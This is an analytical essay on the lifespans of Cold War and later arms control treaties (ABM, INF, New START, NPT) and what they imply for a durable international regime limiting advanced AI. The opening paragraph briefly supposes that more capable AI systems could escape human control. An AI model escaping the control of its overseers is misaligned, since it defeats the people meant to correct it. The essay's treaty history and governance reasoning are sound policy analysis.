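# How long arms control treaties last, and what that implies for managing AI risk indefinitely

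## What would it mean to manage AI risk indefinitely, and why look to arms control?

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. The United States and the Soviet Union made the best-known ones during the Cold War, to limit the danger from nuclear weapons that neither side would give up. Several researchers have since proposed similar agreements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often with a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. They fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help someone kill a very large number of people. How long such an agreement would need to last depends on its purpose.

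They might want to end the danger, which means getting it to stay low even if governments later drop the rules. Or they might settle for bounding it, which means keeping it low with rules that must stay in force for as long as the danger exists.

The research group Convergence Analysis, in an essay on what success in AI governance would look like, describes a plan of each kind. Its plan for bounding is a moratorium, in which states agree that nobody may develop AI beyond a certain threshold and tightly control access to computing power. Developers would still know how to go further, so if the controls stopped, they could start again, probably with better chips and methods than before. Its plan for ending is "defensive acceleration", in which governments and companies steer research so that the defensive uses of AI stay ahead of the offensive ones. For example, programmers would repair software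 before attackers found the holes, and doctors would spot a new pathogen in time to contain it. If that lead held by itself, no treaty would be needed to maintain it, but it is far from certain that it would. A defensive lead that depended on permanent coordination between governments would still be a form of bounding.

An AI Leviathan, as Convergence Analysis calls it, falls between the two. It is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that has the power to enforce safety on everyone. This is still bounding, but no state could withdraw by giving notice, so the history of treaties has little bearing on it. Its main danger is that mistakes in its construction could become permanent.

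### How long is long enough?

Convergence Analysis defines the goal as a state in which existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster) is negligible "either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future". These are very different standards. Suppose a regime, meaning a set of agreed limits with the bodies and checks that uphold them, has a 1 percent chance of lapsing each year. Its chance of surviving is about 90 percent over ten years (0.99 to the tenth power), 37 percent over a century, and about 1 in 23,000 over a thousand years. Such a regime would serve quite well for a decade of planning but would be close to hopeless as a permanent arrangement.

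Convergence Analysis rejects managing AI risk from year to year, as a bank manages its bad loans, because any existential risk that is more than negligible makes catastrophe all but certain given enough time. The group therefore wants an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. An expected time of 500 years corresponds to a constant risk of 0.2 percent a year. This standard applies to the risk of catastrophe rather than to how long a treaty lasts, since a treaty can lapse without a catastrophe following.

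Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals envision an end to the agreement, because broad restrictions would also forgo the benefits of the technology. Finke's example of the opposite view is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has argued that humanity should not develop AI beyond certain levels at all. But in the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Aguirre allows that humanity could build such systems later, once it judged them sufficiently safe. That allowance doesn't include an exit condition, which is a test written into the agreement that settles when its limits may end. Without one, limits meant to last until AI is safe can become indefinite even though nobody chose that.

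### The argument against a permanent regime

The case against relying on permanent limits is short enough to set out in full:

1. A bounding strategy needs a regime that does not lapse while the danger lasts. (A premise about AI.)
2. The closest precedents for such a regime are the negotiated limits on strategic weapons, that is, nuclear weapons, the long-range missiles that carry them and the defenses against those missiles. (A premise about inference, since it picks the cases to reason from.)
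3. Most of the famous limits of this kind lapsed within about thirty years. (A premise about history.)
4. So nobody should rely on a permanent AI regime. (The conclusion, which also takes an inference: that the future will resemble those cases.)

The historical premise is the easiest to check, since treaties have dates, but it depends partly on the words "most" and "famous". A treaty can become famous because it collapsed, and three of the four treaties below were between the same two powers, so their fates were hardly independent.

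Whether AI risk must be managed indefinitely depends on how long the danger would last and how fast it would return once the limits ended. A thirty-year regime would be more than enough if defenses caught up within twenty years, but it would only postpone the danger if the danger lasts as long as anyone knows how to build the systems.

According to Convergence Analysis, nuclear weapons and very advanced AI both offer a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls them, which gives rivals a reason to race. That makes strategic weapons a closer comparison for AI than trade agreements or fishing quotas. The number of parties also looks similar, since only well-resourced companies and states can build the most advanced AI, at least to begin with. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of arms control attempts since ancient times by the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes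 that agreements are more feasible when fewer countries have to join.

It is reasonable to look at the weapons that states badly wanted to keep, because few people expect advanced AI to have little military value. CNAS names a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to restrain it. The ban on lasers that permanently blind people has held remarkably well, as CNAS notes, but armies gave up very little by accepting it.

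The comparison is still imperfect, possibly in a way that matters. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has one use, AI has thousands, most of them peaceful and many profitable. Finke therefore treats AI as a mixed case, because it could kill as many people as nuclear or biological weapons, but restricting it would require economic sacrifices like those under environmental rules. The CNAS researchers were writing about military uses of AI, and thought a ban on all of them was probably infeasible. They also describe arms control as the exception among states, and note that some agreements work only until technology or politics changes. The treaties on record are therefore the cases in which governments managed to agree, and governments would have to reach an agreement on AI before its duration could matter.

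The conclusion is only that we should not rely on being able to manage AI risk indefinitely. It does not imply that such management will fail, much less that it is not worth having.

### Four treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) to a token defense against long-range missiles, eventually one site each with 100 interceptors. It was in force from October 3, 1972 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*) until the American withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002 (Federation of American Scientists). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988 to August 2019, required the same two powers to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*). New START, in force from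 February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and also capped their missiles, bombers and launchers (Kyiv Independent). The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, binds nearly every state in the world and forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, apart from the five that had tested one before 1967.

Nothing has replaced the three treaties that ended. New START's expiry left the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes no negotiations under way in any format.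 The NPT remains in force but is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a consensus document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*), and by November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

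### How a treaty starts and ends

After negotiators settle the text of an arms control treaty, representatives of each state sign it. Signing obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the state normally consents to be bound by the limits only when it ratifies the treaty. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. The treaty then enters into force on the date, or after the event, that its text specifies. The INF Treaty entered into force about six months after it was signed.

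A treaty's duration clause sets how long it runs. New START had a ten-year term, which the parties extended once, by five years, and it then expired without either party having to withdraw. The ABM and INF treaties were of "unlimited duration", which meant that they had no end date, but parties could still leave. *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol, 2002) notes that the article that gave the ABM Treaty its unlimited duration also contained a withdrawal clause. A party could leave if it judged that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and state what the events were, but it did not have to persuade anyone. The other three treaties had much the same clause, with notice of six months for the INF Treaty and three for New START and the NPT.

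A government that suspends a treaty announces that it will stop carrying it out but formally remains a party, unlike one that withdraws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on August 2. The United States could have revoked its notice during those six months, and an article giving the American case in The Moscow Times (2019) held out that possibility if Russia returned to full compliance.

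This list does not include treaties that end because they have done their job. Finke surveyed a range of arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before the parties have reached the goal. Anyone drafting an exit condition for AI will therefore have few examples to follow.

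### Could a treaty simply have no exit?

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on leaving treaties. It does not apply to treaties concluded before it entered into force in 1980, and the United States has never ratified it, but governments, including the American one, accept much of it as customary law. Three of its articles matter most here.

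Under Article 54, a state may withdraw from a treaty, or the parties may terminate it, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent.

Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for ending or leaving it, unless the parties evidently intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

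Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances, and its drafters kept it narrow. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change.

The drafters of an AI agreement could make it legally harder to leave by omitting a withdrawal clause. Finke cites the United Nations Charter as an agreement without termination conditions. All the parties together could still end the agreement, and a single member could invoke Article 62 to get out. Finke suggests such a claim would be likely if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. If other members rejected the claim, the convention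 would send most such disputes to conciliation, which produces only non-binding recommendations. A government that cannot leave lawfully may instead stay and violate the agreement, and Finke warns that violations become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty.

### Formal life and working life

Cheating makes it harder to say how long a treaty lasted. A treaty's formal life runs from its entry into force until it stops being binding. Its working life is the time during which the parties both obeyed its main limits and had their compliance checked. The INF Treaty formally lasted 31 years, but according to the United States, Russia had produced, flight-tested and fielded missiles that the treaty banned before it ended. Russia denied this. New START formally lasted 15 years, but Russia suspended its participation for the last three. The Federation of American Scientists'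 *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report for 2024, according to which Russia was close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times. The United States could not be sure because it no longer had inspectors at Russian bases.

For AI, a treaty's working life matters more than its formal life, because a cap on training doesn't protect anyone if a developer is secretly exceeding it. Working life is also much harder to measure. Both sides usually agree on the date a treaty lapsed, but the evidence that it stopped working earlier is often intelligence that one side asserts and the other rejects. Estimates based on formal life will therefore tend to overstate how long treaties work. Restraint after a lapse does little to offset this. Russia offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification,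 so even full compliance would not have extended the treaty's working life.

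## Why did the ABM and INF treaties, both made to last without limit, end after about thirty years?

The ABM Treaty stayed in force for 29 years and eight months, and the INF Treaty for 31 years and two months. Each ended six months after the United States gave notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause. The main American charge in 2019 was that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, but the United States had made no such accusation about the ABM Treaty when it gave notice in 2001.

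### Why two rivals agreed not to defend themselves

Each superpower relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. If one built a defense that might stop the retaliation, the other would probably add missiles to overwhelm it, and the first would then want more interceptors. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the start of the negotiations to a secret letter of January 1967, in which President Lyndon Johnson made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson wrote that he faced pressure to deploy defenses and to build more weapons that could penetrate Soviet defenses. He expected Soviet leaders to feel compelled to do the same, at colossal cost to both countries and with little gain in security.

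The negotiators put this reasoning into the preamble of the ABM Treaty (1972), which describes limits on defenses as a "substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Article I banned defense of the whole national territory, but Article III allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of long-range missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one site per country.

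The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. That system worked only briefly and had been inactive since 1976, according to a US government fact sheet, *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994). For most of the treaty's life, then, the United States had no working defense of this kind. The treaty made it give up the option of building one on a larger scale.

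The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's compliance with the ABM Treaty using satellites and similar means, which both promised not to obstruct. Neither could inspect the other's sites. They took suspected violations to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and had to review the treaty every five years.

People who wanted to leave the ABM Treaty have long argued that its central theory was wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, maintains that American restraint on defenses never led an opponent to stop building up its offensive forces. Robert Joseph, who worked on the withdrawal in the Bush White House, wrote in The Washington Times (2012) that the signing ushered in the largest Soviet nuclear expansion. The Soviet Union did add thousands of warheads after 1972, so limits on defense were not enough to stop the arms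 race. It is harder to say how many more it would have built against a nationwide American defense.

A more difficult problem was technology that did not exist yet. Missile defenses in 1972 consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars, but later ones might use lasers, for example. The delegations dealt with this in Agreed Statement D, one of seven they initialed on the day of signing (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). If anyone created a system "based on other physical principles" that could do the job of the older components, the parties would discuss specific limits in the Commission and adopt them as amendments. This procedure spared the negotiators from having to predict the technology, but it would work only if both governments still wanted limits when the time came. Finke sees a resemblance to an AI agreement, because the treaty restricted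 future as well as existing technology and meant giving up a possible military advantage.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

An early-warning radar detects incoming missiles, while a battle-management radar directs interceptors toward them. Since the two can be hard to tell apart, Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 the United States discovered by satellite that the Soviet Union was building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The radar faced northeast across Soviet land.

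The Soviet Union apparently put the Krasnoyarsk radar at an illegal site to save money. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two Soviet insiders, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure, so the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred the cheaper site inland. Soviet officials then told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which Agreed Statement F allowed as an exception. But in an internal note of December 1986, reproduced in a George Washington University document collection, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI of the ABM Treaty.

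In August 1988, American officials declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviets leveled the radar (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). They also threatened to call it a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered that October to turn the station into an international space research center, but according to Asia Times the new administration of George H. W. Bush held out for demolition. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers had begun to dismantle it by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990)).

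Correcting the Soviet violation took six years, but the treaty survived. It helped that the radar was 30 stories high, so the two sides argued about its purpose and never about whether it existed. It also helped that Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, which the Americans would not sign while the radar stood. The ABM Treaty then lasted another twelve years, so Soviet cheating is a poor explanation for its end.

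### The dispute over Agreed Statement D

The United States posed the first real test of Agreed Statement D. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on advanced missile defenses, some of them in space. Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based defenses. On the traditional or "narrow" reading, this ban covered every technology. On the "broad" reading, Agreed Statement D allowed both sides to develop and test systems based on new physical principles, and restricted only their deployment. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading on television on October 6, 1985.

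In a memorandum to McFarlane the next day, Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, treated the legal question as ambiguous (Nitze, in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*). In 1972 the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviets had resisted before reluctantly accepting a limit on deployment. Both sides also agreed that the word "create" in Agreed Statement D could cover research, development and testing, so it was unclear whether a party could do all three before any limit applied.

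Nitze warned that reading single sentences in isolation could hurt the United States. The American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on reading Agreed Statement F, which made an exception for space tracking, in light of the treaty's general purpose. If the Americans took Statement D literally, the Soviets could do the same with Statement F. Nitze also saw no need for the broad reading yet, because the narrow one allowed all the research the administration had planned for the next five years.

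Reagan more or less took this advice. His directive of October 11, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the program within the narrow one, even though this made it somewhat slower, more expensive and less technically certain. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, and many European members of NATO opposed it too (Los Angeles Times, *The Reykjavik Summit*).

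Lawyers argued over the broad and narrow readings of the treaty without settling the question. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, found support for the broad reading in the text and the negotiating record. Senator Sam Nunn relied instead on what Nixon administration officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. Both governments had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*). The Clinton administration formally returned to it in July 1993 (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

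New technology therefore strained the treaty for eight years without ending it. That may be because SDI never came close to producing anything to deploy. Joseph instead argues that the limits on testing kept the United States from developing effective defenses, and that critics then cited the lack of effective defenses as a reason to keep the limits. Both explanations could be true, since a ban on testing makes it hard to find out what a technology can do.

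### Smaller missile states and the American notice

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it became unclear who the other party to the ABM Treaty was. In 1997 the United States signed a memorandum that recognized Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as joint successors, but the Senate never ratified it (footnote in *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI). The treaty also limited strategic defenses but not defenses against shorter-range missiles, and it had never defined the line between them. American and Russian negotiators worked out a line in 1997. Some members of Congress responded that the United States should deploy whatever defenses it needed, even if it had to abandon the treaty (Congressional Research Service, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*).

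They were thinking of countries that had never been parties to the ABM treaty. In 1998 the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, led by the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, concluded unanimously that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. In a less urgent estimate of December 2001, which PBS quotes, American intelligence agencies thought the country would most likely face long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran before 2015.

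In the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, a critic calls the Rumsfeld commission's report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, and Iran had not tested one by then. But the commission's forecast started from a decision to build such missiles, and nobody knew when that decision would come or whether it had already been made, so the forecast was hard to refute and equally hard to rely on. The report still shaped the debate, and Rumsfeld was defense secretary again when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

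President George W. Bush announced the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his remarks and the formal notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In the notice, the United States cited as "extraordinary events" the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states and other groups, evidence that some of them would use such weapons against it, and the development of long-range missiles by several states. It gave these as reasons to defend its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. It also noted that the Soviet Union no longer existed and described relations with Russia as cooperative. Bush referred to the attacks of September 11 and said the treaty hindered the development of defenses against terrorists and "rogue states".

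Vladimir Putin said the same day that the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty was mistaken but did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to get through a missile defense. Lavrov (2001) sent his statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*. Russia had refused repeated American proposals to withdraw jointly. Putin also told the Financial Times that he had been ready to modify the treaty and that terrorists and rogue states were unlikely ever to have strategic missiles (Boese, *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*).

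Democratic senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden objected that the ABM treaty was not yet preventing any test the United States needed, and that American military leaders considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the country. Two weeks before the United States announced its withdrawal, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5 for preserving the treaty, with 62 abstentions. In January, the lower house of the Russian parliament condemned the withdrawal by 326 votes to 3, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

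### What ended the ABM Treaty?

The official record best supports the explanation that the United States left the ABM Treaty because of missile threats from countries outside it. A treaty between two countries could not restrict North Korea's missiles, and even a limited defense of all fifty states would have violated Article I. But Democrats as well as Republicans worried about these missiles. President Bill Clinton's administration was already funding work toward a national missile defense in the late 1990s (Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*), yet Clinton called the treaty indispensable and tried to adapt it.

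The change of government explains the timing better. According to Joseph, the White House told departments and embassies within days of Bush's inauguration that the treaty was no longer the cornerstone of American strategy. That was eight months before September 11, so the attacks cannot have been the original reason, although they probably made the announcement easier. Some of the administration's allies had been campaigning against the treaty for much longer. The Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* reports that in 1995 the foundation's study group recommended overturning it. Joseph served under Bush and had reason to stress the president's role, but his account fits the dates.

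Putin's offer suggests that Russia might have accepted an amended ABM treaty that allowed a limited defense against small attacks. But Rumsfeld admitted that the administration had spent most of 2001 looking for a way for both countries to withdraw together. The Bush administration wanted freedom to build defenses that nobody had designed yet, and no new limit on interceptors would have given it that freedom. The end of the Cold War had also made leaving less risky, since Russia was unlikely to respond with a new arms race. It seems plausible that the missile states gave the administration its motive to leave, but that the treaty would have continued, probably with changes, under a president who wanted to keep it.

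### A ban that outlasted its inspections

The INF Treaty went further than the ABM Treaty because it abolished a class of weapons. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich traces the idea to Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, and suggests that the administration partly wanted to look interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Reagan and Gorbachev were still discussing a ceiling of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe, at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev then agreed to a separate treaty on these missiles and, to general surprise, to eliminating them.

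The INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whatever warhead they carried. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The parties had three years to destroy their banned missiles, and they met the deadline, eliminating 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, 2,692 in total. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20, the mobile missile that had most alarmed Western Europe, on May 11, 1991 (Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

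Inspectors could check this on the ground, which no one had been able to do under the ABM Treaty. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that. Each also kept monitors continuously at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The inspections and monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, thirteen years after the INF Treaty entered into force. The negotiators evidently designed the inspections to confirm that the old missiles were gone. But the ban had no end date, and for its last 18 years the parties could check compliance only with satellites and other intelligence, and could raise complaints in a joint body, the Special Verification Commission.

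How long the INF treaty worked depends heavily on what counts as checking. If it means inspections on the ground, the treaty worked for thirteen years. If satellites and intelligence count, it worked until Russia began testing a banned missile. American officials later dated the first flight tests to the late 2000s, which would give the treaty a working life of about twenty years.

### The missile dispute

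The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. By the American account, Russia first flew it well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Either test alone could look legal, but in this account the two together gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range. The American government had begun to raise concerns by 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and publicly declared Russia in violation in July 2014.

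Russian officials denied it and eventually said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. In January 2019 they showed its launch container to foreign military attachés, but the attachés could not determine the missile's range from the container.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty. Its most substantial charge was that the American missile defense site in Romania had banned land-based launchers, since they resembled the ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States replied that the site lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. Russia also objected to American armed drones, which it likened to cruise missiles, and to the target missiles used in defense tests. The Romanian site was part of the defenses that the United States built after leaving the ABM Treaty, so the end of that treaty contributed to the end of the INF Treaty, at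 least by giving Russia a grievance.

In November 2016, the United States and Russia raised their complaints with each other in the Special Verification Commission but resolved nothing, the Congressional Research Service reported. American officials were by then considering new missiles of their own to bring Russia back into compliance. Several analysts warned that responding by leaving arms control agreements would free Russia from all constraints on its nuclear forces. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and it gave formal notice in February 2019.

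Those who favored leaving the INF treaty thought it had come to bind only the United States. They were also concerned about China, which had never been a party and had built a large force of the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued since 2011 that the United States should bring China into the treaty or leave it. In 2007, the United States and Russia had invited other countries to join the ban, without success.

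European members of NATO urged the United States to press Russia to comply before giving up on the INF treaty. George Shultz, who had been Reagan's secretary of state when the two sides negotiated it, also publicly argued for repairing it. The objectors generally did not believe Russia's denials, but they thought that leaving the treaty would make what Russia was doing legal.

### Cheating, China or Trump?

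Cheating explains the end of the INF Treaty much better than the end of the ABM Treaty. But it can't fully explain the INF withdrawal, because the Obama administration had made the same accusation and stayed in. The United States decided to leave after a change of government, as it had in 2001. Bolton had wanted to leave or renegotiate before the United States accused Russia of anything, so China might have been reason enough for him. It is unclear whether China would have been reason enough for Trump without the Russian missile.

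It is also unclear why Russia cheated. Krepon, who calls his account speculative, thinks the Russian General Staff wanted back what Gorbachev had conceded over its objections. The SS-20s in Asia had been part of the Soviet defense against China. Perkovich argues more generally that when the military balance shifts after an agreement, the side that loses from the shift will be tempted to cheat or withdraw. If they are right, China's missiles gave Russia a reason to break the treaty and the United States a reason to leave it.

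New technology mattered less, because ground-launched cruise missiles were not new. But Russia was legally developing similar missiles for its ships, and adapting a ship-launched missile to fire from a truck takes little more work.

The United States got the Krasnoyarsk radar torn down but not the 9M729 missile, in part because the radar was unmistakable from space, whereas the dispute over the missile was about its range and the American evidence was mostly secret. The Soviet government of 1989 also badly wanted a strategic arms treaty. By 2018 the United States had little to offer that Russia wanted as much, and relations had been poor since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia cheated on the INF Treaty and the United States withdrew from it, which fits Perkovich's observation that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Perkovich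 suggests that cheating may be less risky for a government without a free press or an opposition.

### What "unlimited duration" settled

Having no end date seems to have helped the ABM Treaty. Joseph complains that three of the last four presidents to serve under it wanted relief from its limits, and that Reagan and the first President Bush failed to get any. Their advisers always had an argument for staying in, whether that the allies or Congress would object or that future agreements would suffer. His complaint is good evidence that a treaty can outlast a president's dislike of it. A treaty that needed renewing every ten years would have given its opponents several easier chances to end it.

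The withdrawal clause offered less protection than its wording suggests. In 2001, Biden doubted that the threats Bush cited jeopardized America's supreme interests, but he called this objection a "nice legal argument" that was unlikely to stop the president.

The grounds the United States gave in advance for leaving the ABM Treaty were only loosely connected to its eventual decision to leave. In May 1972, Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviets that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests and would be a basis for withdrawal. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century and gave other reasons when it left.

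The duration clauses, then, did not determine how long either treaty lasted. The figure of thirty years also has little significance. If Gorbachev had insisted on keeping the radar and the Americans had carried out their threat, the ABM Treaty could have ended in its seventeenth year, even though Article XV gave it unlimited duration.

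## Why did New START run out in 2026 with nothing to replace it?

When New START's fixed term ended on February 5, 2026, the United States and Russia had not agreed on a replacement. Earlier limits on strategic weapons had also expired before a successor was ready, in 1977 and 2009, but both times the two sides found a way to continue arms control.

### Five agreements and the gaps between them

The superpowers first limited their offensive weapons in the Interim Agreement of 1972, which the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced along with the ABM Treaty. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at roughly what each side had built or begun to build. It did not limit warheads, and since both countries were learning to put several on one missile, their arsenals kept growing. The agreement's five-year term ended in October 1977, before negotiators had finished the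 next one, so each government announced separately that it would keep to the old limits while they talked.

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. The Senate never voted, but both sides largely observed the treaty anyway. Even Reagan, who had campaigned against it, said he would not undercut it as long as the Soviets showed the same restraint. In 1986, after accusing them of several violations, he dropped this policy, and that November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles.

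The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 was the first of these agreements to require deep cuts and to let each side inspect the other's strategic bases. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Those three countries first had to agree to give them up, so START I did not enter into force until December 1994. A second START treaty, signed in 1993, never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

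By then Bush and Putin had signed the much shorter Moscow Treaty. It required each side to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I. START I expired in December 2009, four months before the two countries signed New START. The Moscow Treaty still bound them, but neither could inspect the other. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to continue in the spirit of START I, and inspections resumed after New START entered into force, 14 months after START I expired.

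| Agreement | In force | Main limits for each side | Inspections on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1972 to October 1977 | Missile launchers, at about existing numbers | None |
| SALT II | Never | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | None |
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 missiles and bombers | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 to February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own |
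| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Up to 18 a year |

The Federation of American Scientists describes the expiry of New START as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, no treaty capped the offensive forces between October 1977 and December 1994. For about nine of those 17 years the two governments mostly kept to limits that they had only promised to respect, and after that the United States did not promise even this much. Binding limits covered about 36 of the 53 years from SALT I to the end of New START. (Whether to count all this as one interrupted regime or as several short ones makes a large difference to any estimate of how long such limits last.)

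Promising to keep observing a treaty's limits is a fairly well-tried way of getting from one treaty to the next, but such a promise is easy to drop. Reagan did not have to give six months' notice or cite extraordinary events before he exceeded the SALT II limits.

### What New START required

New START allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and to keep another 100 launchers and bombers that were not in use. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the limit on unused launchers and bombers was meant to stop a country from keeping hundreds of empty launchers that it could quickly fill if it decided to break the treaty. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real ceiling was somewhat higher than 1,550.

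The parties had seven years to get down to these numbers, until February 2018, and both did.

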